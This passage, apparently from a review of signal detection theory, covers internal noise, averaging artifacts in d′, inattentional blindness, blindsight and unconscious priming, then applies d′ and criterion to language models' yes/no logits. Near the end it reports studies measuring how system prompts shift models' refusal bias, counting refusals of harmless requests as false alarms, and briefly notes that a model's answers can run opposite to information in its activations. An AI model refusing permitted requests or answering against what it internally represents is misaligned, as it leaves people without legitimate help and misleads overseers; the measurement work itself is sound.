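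Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, argue that this confusion has affected real conclusions. People need more contrast to see fine stripes than coarse ones, and earlier work with the method had blamed both higher internal noise and lower efficiency. Baldwin and colleagues tested five experienced observers, including two of themselves, at one coarse and one fine spacing. The observers detected striped patches in noise and also on top of fixed-contrast patches, a task that reveals how the visual system's response grows with contrast. That growth is not linear. A common formula for it is:

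response = c^p / (z + c^q)

where c is contrast, p and q set the shape of the curve, and z is a constant that represents suppression by other activity in the visual system. At low contrast the response is roughly c^p/z, so a larger z shrinks it, and a fixed amount of noise then does more harm. Baldwin and colleagues found that a change in z explained the loss of sensitivity for fine stripes, and that it had only looked like a change in noise. Part of it came from the optics of the eye. Once they allowed for these effects, their observers' efficiency was close to ideal.

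The kind of external noise also matters, because visual static contains many spatial frequencies, and those far from the target's can suppress the response to it instead of just making it more variable. Baldwin and colleagues avoided this by randomly varying the contrast of the target pattern itself. Their study tested few people and only two stripe widths, but it offers a working alternative explanation for the same kind of data. If A's and B's scores separate when external noise is added, this can prove that A and B differ in kind, but attributing the difference to internal noise also requires a correct model of the response.

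### How much internal noise people have

Double-pass experiments, which repeat the same noisy stimuli and count how often the answers change, give another estimate of internal noise. One pooled set contains 419 such estimates from 40 people across 20 projects, with tasks ranging from detecting bursts of sound to judging details of natural scenes.

The average internal noise was 1.35 times the external noise, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The ratio was between 0.8 and 0.9 in simple visual tasks, in line with earlier estimates, and 1.9 in tasks that required depth perception. It was higher on average for hearing than for vision (1.7 against 1.3), but d′ did not differ significantly between the two. Overall, d′ and internal noise were not significantly correlated.

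This is direct evidence that people with similar d′ can have very different amounts of internal noise, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated in general. The experimenters chose signals that would give about 75% correct, which kept d′ close to 1 and left little variation for internal noise to correlate with. The spread in internal noise is too large to be mostly sampling error, since the estimates used about 570 trials each on average.

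These figures also imply a limit on efficiency. If an observer processed the stimulus perfectly and then added noise x times as large as the external noise, efficiency would be 1/(1 + x²), or about 0.37 when x is 1.3. Measured human efficiencies are often close to this, but people can also lose information without adding noise, so the match doesn't show that their processing is ideal apart from the added noise. This internal noise also isn't quite the same quantity as σ_eq, because the double-pass method measures variability while the external noise is clearly visible, and that noise may itself make the observer more variable.

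### Whether two observers find the same trials hard

Two observers can also have the same d′ but make their errors on different trials. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* notes that a person and a computer model might choose each answer equally often but disagree on individual trials, for example because they rely on different features of the image.

Sebastian and Geisler (2018), in *Decision-variable correlation*, extended signal detection theory to cover this. They assume that two observers see the same trials and that each computes a decision variable, another name for the internal response. Six numbers describe their joint performance: a d′ and a criterion for each observer, and a correlation between their decision variables for signal trials and another for noise trials. The correlations are kept separate because any two competent observers respond more strongly to signals than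 to noise, which would produce a correlation if the trials were pooled. The correlation on signal trials measures whether signals that seem unusually weak to one observer also seem weak to the other.

Two unbiased observers who each have a d′ of 2 get 84% of trials right. If their decision variables are uncorrelated within each kind of trial, they give the same answer 73% of the time, because both are usually right. With a correlation of 0.5 they agree on 81% of trials, and with a correlation of 1 they agree on all of them, although each observer's d′ is still 2.

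Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of similarity, and standard corrections for chance do not solve this problem. Cohen's kappa compares agreement with the level expected from how often each observer says "yes". If two unbiased observers have uncorrelated decision variables and see equal numbers of signal and no-signal trials, kappa is 0.15 when both have a d′ of 1 and 0.47 when both have a d′ of 2. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *A signal detection framework for interpreting behavioral similarity*, report that kappa and similar measures depend on d′, the criteria and the balance of trials as well as on the correlation between decision variables. They found that the correlation itself can be estimated reliably from realistic numbers of trials.

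Decision-variable correlation also avoids the problem of units, because stretching either observer's axis evenly doesn't change the correlation. But internal noise limits how high the correlation can be. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* applies the double-pass formula to decision variables. By that formula, if an observer's internal noise is 1.3 times the external noise, their two passes have a correlation of only 0.37. Two people who processed the stimuli identically, each with that much independent internal noise, would correlate no better with each other. A low correlation between observers therefore suggests different strategies only if each observer's own two passes correlate much better than the two observers do.

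Researchers can estimate the same correlation from recordings. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings of two monkeys' visual cortex responses to 3,200 images of objects from eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the combination of nerve-cell responses that best separated the two, which gave each image a decision variable. They did the same with the activations of 43 neural networks trained to classify images. They then corrected the correlations between decision variables for noise, using the agreement between random halves of the cells or network units.

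The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on a standard image test tended to resemble the monkeys less (a correlation of −0.70 across networks). But these decision variables are the researchers' best readout of the recordings. The monkeys were only looking at the pictures, and their brains may use the same activity differently when they have to choose. With only two animals, we also can't tell how much monkeys normally differ.

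### From one task to another

In the simplest case, d′ should be the same across tasks. For two-alternative forced choice, the Acoustical Society of America's ASA Standards define d′ as √2·z(proportion correct). The listener with a yes/no d′ of 1.88 should get 91% correct in forced choice, which this formula converts back to 1.88. Tanner reports that the two procedures gave the same results for listeners detecting tones in noise.

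This agreement holds for the same signals in the same background. Gold and colleagues point out that when the tasks differ, a difference in raw performance could come from the information available or from how the observer uses it. Dividing by the ideal observer's performance removes the differences in available information, but the result can still vary a great deal.

Pelli and Farell compared detecting a letter with identifying which of 26 letters it was. Equivalent noise was about the same in both tasks, but efficiency was ten times lower for detection. In strong external noise, that would make d′ for detection about a third of what it would be if detection were as efficient as identification. Other experiments also gave identical estimates of equivalent noise whether people identified one of 2 gratings, 26 letters or 2,000 words. The tenfold difference in efficiency is less certain to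 hold generally, because the detection result came from a single observer.

Efficiency also depends on the background. Conrey and Gold (2009), in *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise*, asked people to recognise striped patches and three-dimensional objects in different kinds of visual noise. Efficiency was generally highest in coarse, blotchy noise, lower in white noise, and lowest in fine-grained noise. Each ideal observer was given the same noise as the people, so the physical difficulty of the backgrounds cannot explain these differences.

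Tanner had already tried and failed to describe a listener with one such number. He matched people to an ideal observer that was uncertain about the signal, hoping that the amount of uncertainty would characterise each person. But the amount changed with the signal's strength, perhaps because strong tones refreshed the listener's memory of what to listen for. When he added a loud marker tone with the same pitch and timing as the signal, people no longer had to remember either, and they performed as if only added noise limited them, so what limited performance also depended on the task. There is good support for carrying d′ over between yes/no and forced-choice versions of the same discrimination, but little support for carrying it over more widely.

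### Measurement invariance in memory tests

Test designers face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A vocabulary question about skiing would fail this requirement if city children got it wrong more often than mountain children with equally good vocabularies.

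Item response theory checks for such failures by modelling every question separately. Its combination with signal detection theory gives each person a sensitivity and a criterion, and each item a term of its own, b. In a simple version, with Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x:

P("old" to a studied item) = Φ(d′/2 − c + b)

P("old" to a new item) = Φ(−d′/2 − c + b)

Without b, these are the usual equations for the hit and false-alarm rates. An item with a high b seems familiar to everyone, which makes it easy to judge correctly if they studied it and hard if they did not.

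Researchers fitted models of this kind to tests of memory for words, faces and objects, each taken by 1,249 to 1,338 US Marines and Navy corpsmen. The models fitted all three tests adequately. There was little sign that particular items favoured people with more or less education, so in this sample a given estimate of d′ seems to describe performance the same way across education levels.

The check cannot detect a bias that makes every studied face and every new face harder for one group by the same amount, because this would appear in the model as a lower d′ for that group. It also compares only answers, so it cannot show whether two people with the same estimated d′ have the same internal noise or efficiency.

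The same analysis found that the precision of the estimates depended on ability. A test gives little information about people who find its items too easy or too hard, so a difference of 0.5 in d′ can be well established in one part of the range and mostly error in another. This uneven precision affected how the data related to a history of head injury. After allowing for the average effect of injury, the remaining differences between people were skewed, with a long tail where the estimates were least precise.

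Separating an item's difficulty from bias requires data from many people. *Face identification proficiency test designed using item response theory* explains that each pair of photographs in a face-matching test shows either the same person or two different people, so it can produce hits or false alarms but not both. d′ therefore can't be calculated for a single pair. Memory researchers can get around this by having some people study a word and others see it only in the test, although each person still responds to the word only once.

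### What averaging does to d′

Most studies ignore differences between items and calculate d′ from total hits and false alarms. Pratte, Rouder and Morey show how this can distort the result in *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects*. Suppose half the words in a test are hard, with a d′ of 1, and half are easy, with a d′ of 3. The equal-variance model holds for every word, and the average d′ is 2. The table gives the d′ a researcher would calculate from the combined hit rate, with the criterion measured from the mean for new words.

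| Criterion | False-alarm rate (F) | Combined hit rate (H) | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 2.36 |

Mixing easy and hard words spreads out the distribution for studied words, so the data look as if they came from an unequal-variance observer. Pratte and colleagues calculate that the apparent σ would be 1.39, although the true value is 1 for every word. As a result, the calculated d′ changes with the criterion.

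Averaging hit and false-alarm rates across people can give the wrong d′ even when they all have the same d′. If two people both have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other has a c of 1, their average hit rate is 0.74 and their average false-alarm rate is 0.26. These averages give a d′ of 1.28.

The example with easy and hard words suggests that the lopsided ROC curves in memory research may come from averaging. Pratte and colleagues tested this with 97 students, who each studied 240 words and then rated 480. Their hierarchical model jointly estimated the effects of each person, each word and the delay between study and test. Estimated d′ ranged from 0.12 to 2.44 across people and from 0.21 to 3.60 across words. After the model accounted for this variation, σ was still 1.36, so averaging did not explain the asymmetry. Simulated data with equal variances gave an average estimate of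 only 1.04. The estimate reached 1.21 in a deliberately unfavourable simulation, where people and studied words interacted in ways the model ignored.

Averaging left σ almost unchanged in these data (1.26) because new words varied about as much as studied ones, so both distributions widened by similar amounts. Pratte and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other experiments. If one way of studying produced more variation between words than another, averaging would create a difference in σ between the two conditions.

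Averaging affected d′ more seriously. The more Pratte and colleagues averaged, the lower the estimate was and the more certain it appeared. The 95% interval for d′ was 0.28 wide in the full model and 0.05 wide after complete averaging. Complete averaging treats more than 46,000 answers as independent, even though they came from 97 people and 480 words. A researcher comparing two groups, or two language models tested on the same limited set of questions, could easily mistake a difference between the sampled items or people for a difference in sensitivity.

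## What a d′ value shows about an observer's inner states

An observer who reliably tells two inputs apart must have internal states that differ between those inputs. This is true whatever the observer's criterion, internal noise or efficiency, and it lets us put a minimum on how much the states differ.

### A lower bound on the information inside

Let X be everything inside the observer that the answer depends on, whether that is a single number or the activity of a million nerve cells. Let f_S(x) and f_N(x) be the probability densities of X on signal and no-signal trials, and let r(x) be the probability that the observer answers "yes" when X has the value x. The rule r can be anything, including a fixed criterion, a wavering one or a coin toss. The hit and false-alarm rates are then:

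H = ∫ r(x) f_S(x) dx

F = ∫ r(x) f_N(x) dx

Subtracting one from the other gives:

H − F = ∫ r(x) [f_S(x) − f_N(x)] dx

As in Tanner's proof for the ideal observer, the integral is largest when the observer always says "yes" where the bracket is positive and never where it is negative. The largest value, D, depends only on X, so for any decision rule:

H − F ≤ D

D is 0 if X has the same distribution on both kinds of trial, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. For the listener with H = 0.80 and F = 0.15, D must be at least 0.65. If there are equal numbers of each kind of trial, someone who could read X directly and use it perfectly would get at least 82.5% of trials right. They might do much better than that, because the listener may be using X badly.

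H − F is a poor way to compare observers whose criteria differ, but it is a valid lower bound whatever the distributions of X. d′ gives a similar bound only with an added assumption. If X is a single number with normal distributions of equal spread, their separation must be at least the observed d′, which is 1.88 for this listener.

The bound applies to X as a whole, so it doesn't show which part of X carried the information. This matters in research on perception without awareness, where experimenters often flash a shape, the prime, just before a second shape that makes the prime hard to see. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, point out that people who have to identify the prime may rely on flicker, apparent motion or a feeling of conflict between two responses. If they also have to respond quickly to the second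 shape, they may notice that they make more errors when the two shapes differ. After an error, they can guess that the prime was the opposite of the second shape. Their d′ would rise because of information they got from noticing their own errors.

We can infer even less about X from a d′ of zero, because it sets a lower bound of zero, which any internal state satisfies. The observer may have information and ignore it, or lose it before answering. Schmidt and colleagues compare a measure of awareness to a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks. A still needle shows that the pressure has not changed only if the needle responds to every change, however small. No psychological measure is that sensitive. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 trials of each kind and no bias, an estimated d′ of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.35.

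### Scoring below chance

If an observer says "yes" more often to no-signal trials than to signal trials, d′ is negative. A hit rate of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of 0.80 give a d′ of −1.88. Reversing every answer would give +1.88, so D must again be at least 0.65. An observer without information can score below zero by luck, but a reliably negative d′ requires information that the observer uses in reverse. (A language model's answers can also run opposite to the information in its activations.)

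Clinicians use below-chance scores to test for feigned blindness, deafness or memory loss. Suppose a patient claims to be completely deaf, and on each of 100 trials the clinician plays a tone in one of two intervals and asks the patient to guess which. A deaf patient should get about 50 right, with a 2.8% chance of getting 40 or fewer and a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer. A score of 35, which is a d′ of about −0.54, would be strong evidence that the patient heard some of the tones and avoided the right answers. Clinicians can test for feigned blindness in the same way, using lights instead of tones, and for feigned memory loss by asking which of two pictures the patient saw earlier.

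A test that looks for below-chance scores will miss many people who are faking hearing loss. Someone who hears every tone but answers at random will score at chance, and someone who deliberately answers wrongly with a probability of 60% on each trial will score 40 or fewer out of 100 only about 54% of the time. A score below chance also doesn't show that the errors were deliberate, because a patient who hears the tones but has mixed up the two response buttons would also score below chance.

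### People who say they noticed nothing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to report something plainly visible because one's attention is elsewhere. In the best-known example, about half the people counting basketball passes failed to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The usual interpretation is that those who failed to report the gorilla were unaware of it, and several theories of consciousness rely on such results as evidence that awareness requires attention. But these results are answers to a yes/no question, which depend on each person's criterion for saying yes.

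*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments with over 25,000 people in total. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the left or right edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had not noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of these 107, 63.6% chose correctly, giving a d′ of 0.51.

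The line is unexpected only once, so each person contributed a single answer. Nartker and colleagues therefore treated the whole group as one observer, a "super subject", so the lower bound applies to the group and not to each person in it. The group would get 63.6% right if 27% knew where the line was and the other 73% guessed.

A later experiment asked 5,296 people how confident they were in their answer about noticing, to check whether the result came from people who were unsure. The 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still had a d′ of 0.34 for the side. This is good evidence that some information was present even in this group. But a d′ of 0.34 corresponds to just under 60% correct, which the group could reach if only 19% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed.

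People in the other experiments also answered questions about colour and shape. Some of them were shown no extra object, and their answers to the question about noticing gave its false-alarm rate. The table gives d′ for the people who denied noticing the object, and c for everyone's answers to the question about noticing.

| Unexpected object | Denied noticing it | d′ of those who denied it | c |
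|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 | 0.45 |

The high d′ for black and white shapes may be misleading, because someone who noticed nothing could have guessed the object's colour without any visual information about it. People in that experiment were counting the bounces of either black or white squares, and they missed 87% of the objects in the other colour but only 29% of those in the matching colour, so a missed object was probably the colour they had been ignoring. This strategy was not available with orange and green shapes, and d′ for colour fell to 0.12. That was still significantly above zero, but it corresponds to only about 52% correct, and the d′ for shape corresponds to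 about 55%. The d′ for side was not significantly above zero in either experiment with moving objects.

Nartker and colleagues interpret the positive values of c as a sign that people underreport what they see, but we should also expect a positive c from people who think an unusual object is unlikely. In the experiment with orange and green shapes, d′ for noticing was 2.01. At that d′, the formula for the best criterion gives a c of 0.45 for someone who cares equally about both kinds of error and thinks the object has a 29% chance of appearing. Witt and colleagues also showed that c cannot distinguish a bias in perception from a bias in the decision.

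The experiments are strong evidence that inattention does not remove all visual information, but weaker evidence about awareness. Nartker and colleagues suggest that the people who denied noticing anything were partly aware of the object, because deliberately judging what something looked like is normally a sign of conscious perception. They call this conclusion tentative and accept that the information could have been unconscious.

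### The dispute over blindsight

When someone answers "not seen", they may have had no visual experience, or they may have had one too weak to meet a conservative criterion. *The old and new criterion problems* calls deciding between these the criterion problem. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about it most persistently over blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet perform well when they have to guess what is there.

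Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, argues that such people may see consciously but poorly, and say "no" because their criterion is conservative. Doctors map the blind area by asking whether the patient sees a light at various points, which is a yes/no task, but the impressive results come from forced choice, where bias matters little. In experiments by Azzopardi and Cowey, a much-studied patient known as GY had an average c of 1.87 in yes/no tasks and 0.01 in forced choice. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 1.87 would say "yes" to only 19% of the stimuli, but would choose the right interval 92% of the time in forced choice. (GY may not always be so cautious, since an additional task in these experiments encouraged him not to guess.)

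He also reported far more of the lights when the experimenters asked whether he was "aware" of anything than when they asked whether he "saw" anything. Another patient seemed to have blindsight when she answered yes or no, but not when she used a four-point scale that allowed for vague impressions. Phillips notes that the more lenient questions could bias patients in the opposite direction, leading them to exaggerate their awareness.

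A conservative criterion can't explain all of GY's results. For moving stimuli, his d′ was about the same in yes/no and forced-choice tasks, as it should be if only his criterion differed. For stationary striped patterns, it was significantly higher in forced choice. This may be because his criterion varied from trial to trial, which would lower d′ in the yes/no task. Phillips concludes that GY's vision is not simply a weaker version of normal vision, but says that this doesn't make it unconscious.

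In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply to a later paper by Phillips. They rely on an experiment in which the stimuli were weaker on GY's normal side, so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the normal side and 3% on the blind side. General caution can't explain this difference, because the comparison was within one person in one experiment. He was also equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, but his bets on the blind side were a poorer guide to which answers were correct.

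Phillips suggests that GY may apply a different criterion on each side because what he experiences on the blind side is so unlike ordinary vision. Michel and Lau ask why this would affect his reports of awareness but not how often he bets, and cite evidence that people find it hard to use different criteria for different locations. The betting result is their best evidence because it suggests that GY could not tell from trial to trial how well he was doing, though a very poor conscious experience might have the same effect. Michel and Lau answer that GY should have learned to use such an experience after years of practice, which is plausible but hard to test in one patient, who also has damage elsewhere in his brain. They also accept that equal discrimination may not mean equal detection.

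Each side also suggests that some of GY's answers may depend on a different state from the one we care about. Phillips mentions the old suggestion that patients guess correctly by sensing their own reflexes, such as blinks or changes in the pupils, in which case blindsight might not involve vision in the usual sense. Michel and Lau suggest that patients sometimes report awareness because they have learned that certain eye movements mean that something has appeared. If so, a patient's "yes" might not be a report of seeing.

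The main disagreement is over whether awareness can differ between two conditions when sensitivity is the same. Michel and Lau argue that it can. Nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but this does not give us faint experiences of elephants. Michel and Lau infer that activity must pass a certain level, the perceptual criterion, before it produces an experience. This level can differ from the level a person requires before saying "yes". The perceptual criterion may also explain why GY's criterion wavers, since someone who experiences nothing has nothing to base a stable criterion on.

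An experiment on mice provides good evidence that a shift in the criterion, c, can begin in perception. Researchers altered activity in the visual cortex unpredictably from one presentation to the next. The measured criterion shifted with little change in sensitivity, and the mice probably could not have adjusted their decisions that quickly. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in GY.

### The same primes with different values of d′

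Much of the evidence for unconscious perception comes from healthy people who respond to primes they seem unable to identify. Experimenters show that the prime affects some other response, then use a separate test to show that d′ for identifying it is close to zero. Vermeiren and Cleeremans (2012) found in *The Validity of d′ Measures* that the result of this test depends heavily on how the experimenter runs it.

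In one experiment, 18 students saw an arrow (the prime) for 13 milliseconds, followed after a short gap by a larger arrow (the target). They had to report the target's direction as quickly as possible. They took 336 milliseconds on average when the arrows pointed the same way and 402 when the arrows pointed in opposite directions, so the prime clearly influenced them. They then tried to identify the prime in three tests.

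| Test | What followed the prime | What the students judged | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | An arrow | The prime | 0.62 |
| Switch | An arrow or a rectangle | The prime before a rectangle, otherwise the target arrow | 1.32 |
| Neutral target | A rectangle | The prime | 2.04 |

For an unbiased observer, these values correspond to about 62%, 75% and 85% correct. The difference between the last two tests suggests that dividing attention between prime and target made the prime harder to identify, though the switch test may also have differed in difficulty. The students scored lowest on the standard test, partly because they tended to report the target's direction by mistake when the gap was short. The two arrows pointed the same way on half the trials, so someone who always reported the target's direction would be right half the time and have a d′ of zero, even if they saw every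 prime perfectly.

Making the students wait 800 milliseconds before answering also raised the average d′ from 1.11 to 1.54. Vermeiren and Cleeremans suggest that a conscious impression of the prime takes time to develop. The wait may also just have given the students more time to decide.

With the two shortest gaps and no waiting time, d′ in the standard test was not significantly different from zero, although the primes affected response times at every gap. A researcher who used only this test would have concluded that the students responded to primes they could not identify. In the neutral-target test, d′ was above zero at the same gaps. The rectangle may have interfered less with both the students' perception of the prime and their answers, so they may have had less information in the standard test. Even so, the difference between the tests is reason enough to distrust a d′ of zero as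 evidence that people were unaware.

### Sorting trials by what people report

A stimulus that gives everyone a d′ of zero is hard to find, so many researchers instead ask people to rate how clearly they saw the stimulus on each trial, then analyse only the trials with the lowest rating. This method is called post hoc selection. Recent recommendations by 32 researchers allow it, but Schmidt and colleagues argue that post hoc selection confuses sensitivity with the criterion.

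Suppose people judge whether a prime was a square or a diamond with a d′ of 2, and get 84% right overall. If they give the lowest rating whenever the internal response is within a quarter of a standard deviation of the midpoint, they give it on about 12% of trials and get only 56% of those right. With a d′ of 1, they would get 53% right on such trials. Accuracy on the lowest-rated trials is near chance in both cases because the evidence on those trials happened to be nearly balanced, so it doesn't show whether people could discriminate the stimuli well.

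In their earlier experiment, accuracy rose from 59.0% at the lowest visibility rating to 64.3%, 72.2% and 93.3% at the higher ones. Overall accuracy was 68.8%, corresponding to a d′ of about 0.98, but the lowest-rated trials alone would suggest a d′ of 0.46. Calculating a separate d′ for each rating gives values that are too low for trials rated unclear and too high for those rated clear.

These results are strong evidence that a low rating does not prove the stimulus was impossible to discriminate. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the person had no experience on that trial. Michel and Lau argue that a stimulus can be detectable over many trials without being consciously perceived on every one, and Schmidt and colleagues accept that visibility itself may vary from trial to trial. Even then, a rating reflects both what the person experienced and where they placed their criterion.

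The same problem affects brain recordings. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 1.5 and sets the criterion midway between the no-signal and signal means. Measured from the no-signal mean, the average internal response to the signal is 0.17 on trials the observer calls "unseen" and 1.89 on trials they call "seen". If the observer raises the criterion to 1.5, these averages rise to 0.70 and 2.30 because the weaker "seen" trials are now called "unseen". The average over all signal trials is still 1.5. A researcher who compared only the "unseen" trials before and after the change would wrongly conclude that unconscious processing had become stronger.

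Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues, in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, found this effect in simulations and two EEG experiments. They trained a classifier to tell from the EEG whether a target was present, then tested it on trials where people had used either a conservative or a liberal criterion. In both experiments, the criterion changed how well the classifier did on "seen" trials, "unseen" trials or both, and conservative criteria tended to produce larger effects. Using a four-point awareness scale in one of the experiments did not solve the problem. Different numbers of trials could not explain the result, because the researchers had made them equal.

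Schmidt and colleagues recommend looking for conditions in which two measures change in opposite directions. With some displays, lengthening the gap between prime and target makes the prime harder to identify but increases its effect on response times. If both measures depended only on the same conscious information, and neither fell as that information increased, they could not change in opposite directions. This argument doesn't require a d′ of zero or a perfectly sensitive measure. It shows that the effect on response times depends on something the identification task does not capture, but it doesn't show that people are completely unaware of the prime.

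### How to check a measure of awareness

Michel argues in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that scientists can calibrate measures of awareness. The paper replies to sceptics, who say we can't check such a measure the way we check a smoke alarm, by lighting a fire and seeing whether it goes off. They argue that we would first need to know when people are aware, and that we can find this out only by using such a measure.

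He compares the problem to the history of the thermometer. Scientists had no independent way to measure temperature, so they compared thermometers containing air, mercury and different kinds of alcohol, and investigated why they disagreed. Agreement between instruments with different sources of error is a good sign that they measure the same thing. Researchers on consciousness can likewise compare reports of seeing with confidence ratings, bets and performance, starting from cases that nobody disputes. For example, people discriminate objects better, and are more often conscious of them, when the objects are in front of them than when they are behind their heads.

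Experimenters can check whether people are more confident when they are right. If they are, the information behind their answers is probably also available to them when they judge their own performance, and the simplest explanation is that they consciously saw the stimulus. Above-chance performance with confidence unrelated to accuracy suggests unconscious perception. Michel acknowledges that some other factor could affect both accuracy and confidence, though he doubts there is a good candidate.

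This convincingly answers the claim that calibration is impossible in principle, but it helps less in the cases researchers most disagree about. In blindsight, the measures conflict, and their agreement in ordinary vision doesn't show which one to trust. Agreement can also mislead if all the measures share a bias, such as a reluctance to report weak experiences. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (2025) argues that Michel leaves the most pressing reasons for scepticism unanswered. It proposes searching for regularities in nature by repeatedly asking what would best explain the evidence, then using those regularities to identify errors in people's reports.

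### Introspection as signal detection

A theory of when people's reports about their own experiences are likely to be wrong would make calibration easier, and Morales offers one in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*. He defines introspection as attending to one's current experiences in order to judge them, and treats it as an ordinary ability that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

In Morales's model, the signal is the experience itself. A more intense experience tends to produce a stronger introspective response, though the response varies from occasion to occasion. The person reports the experience if the response exceeds a criterion. People should therefore be very accurate about severe pains and vivid images, and less accurate about mild pains and faint images. Morales argues that this explains why introspection can seem infallible to philosophers who think mainly about strong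 pains and bright colours.

Two people with the same mild pain may give different reports because their criteria differ. Introspection may also change the experience, since paying attention to a pain can make it more intense.

This model is hard to test because the experimenter controls only the stimulus, not the experience. To calculate d′ for introspection, we would need to know how often people report a pain on no-signal trials, when they don't have one. We can still calculate how well reports distinguish between stimuli. If the stimulus affects the reports only through the experience, the lower-bound argument applies, and the experiences must differ at least as much as the reports do. But a person might report a pain because they saw the needle, or deny seeing a light because they expect to be blind there. The d′ from their reports would be the same whether or not the information had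 passed through an experience.

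## Measuring sensitivity and criterion in a language model's answers

Before a language model answers a yes/no question, it computes a score for each possible answer, and anyone who runs the model can record those scores.

To calculate d′ for a model, researchers first decide which inputs count as signal and which output counts as "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 openly available models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a tool suited a situation. One question describes food that is very cold, gives the goal of bringing it back to normal, and asks whether using a hotplate is a wise choice. A second question is the same except that the food is very hot. The cold-food question is a signal trial, and the hot-food question is a no-signal trial. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*,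 treated unsafe requests as signals and counted a refusal as "yes", so refusing a harmless request was a false alarm.

### The log-odds of the two answers

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next word. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which can be parts of words.) The difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No" is the log-odds of the two answers, or the margin:

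m = logit(Yes) − logit(No) = ln[P(Yes)/P(No)]

A model that always gives the more likely answer answers "Yes" when the margin m is above 0. The margin therefore serves as the internal response, with the criterion at 0. The experimenter can record m once for each item and then calculate how the model would have answered under any other criterion.

Suppose four signal items have margins of 3, 1, −0.5 and −2, and four no-signal items have margins of 0.5, −1, −3 and −4. With the criterion at 0, the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.25. Lowering the criterion to −1.5 raises the hit rate to 0.75 and the false-alarm rate to 0.50. The signal item has the higher margin in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.81. A person would have to rate their confidence, or answer under several payoffs, to provide the same kind of curve.

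Dong and colleagues used this method on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They accepted a model's margins only if the sign of m matched at least 99% of the model's actual answers. The method needs a fixed place in the reply where the model commits to one of a few answers. A sixth benchmark had no such place because models wrote free-form replies, so they could calculate only d′ and c for it.

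The probability of "Yes" could replace the margin as the axis, since it puts the items in the same order and gives the same ROC curve. The margin is the last step before the answer, and earlier layers may hold information that never reaches it. Probes can test for that information.

### Where the spread comes from

A person's internal response to the same faint tone varies, but if a model with fixed weights receives exactly the same prompt a hundred times, the margin is essentially the same each time. The two distributions behind a model's d′ are therefore distributions over items, and the standard deviation that serves as the unit of d′ measures how much the items differ from one another:

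d′ = (average margin on signal items − average margin on no-signal items) / standard deviation across items

A language model's d′ depends on the item set as well as the model. If the two groups' average margins are 4 apart and the standard deviation within each group is 2, d′ is 2. If the researcher then adds some oddly worded items that leave the averages alone but double the standard deviations, d′ falls to 1, even though the model hasn't changed.

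This makes it risky to rank models by d′. The highest d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth report is 4.08, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 3.02 for the best openly available model, Gemma 4 31B. But they tested the open models on 850 requests and, to save money, tested Gemini and two other commercial models on only 28 to 30. Only 8 of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. The estimates of d′ changed when the analysis covered only those 28, and Gupta and Tanwisuth warn against comparing absolute values across the different sets.

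Repetition does not help much either, since the sample size that matters is the number of items. Dong and colleagues ran nine models twice with some randomness in the choice of answer, and the two runs agreed on 93% to 100% of questions. Part of that agreement may come from models that answer "No" to nearly everything, but counting both runs as independent trials would still make the results look more certain than the data support.

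### When every signal trial gets a "yes"

Extreme hit or false-alarm rates can make a model's d′ misleading even when the number of items is reasonably large. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models can distinguish their own words from a user's. On each trial, the model either received a complete pair of words and copied the second, or received one word and generated a second. It then labelled the second word "internal" (its own) or "external". We can treat the model's own words as signals and the answer "internal" as "yes".

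In the first experiment, the model answered while the word was still in front of it, in the same conversation. All six models identified their own words on 100% of trials. With 144 trials of each kind, the log-linear rule turns a perfect hit rate into a z(H) of 2.70 for every model, which leaves:

d′ = 2.70 − z(F)

c = ½d′ − 2.70

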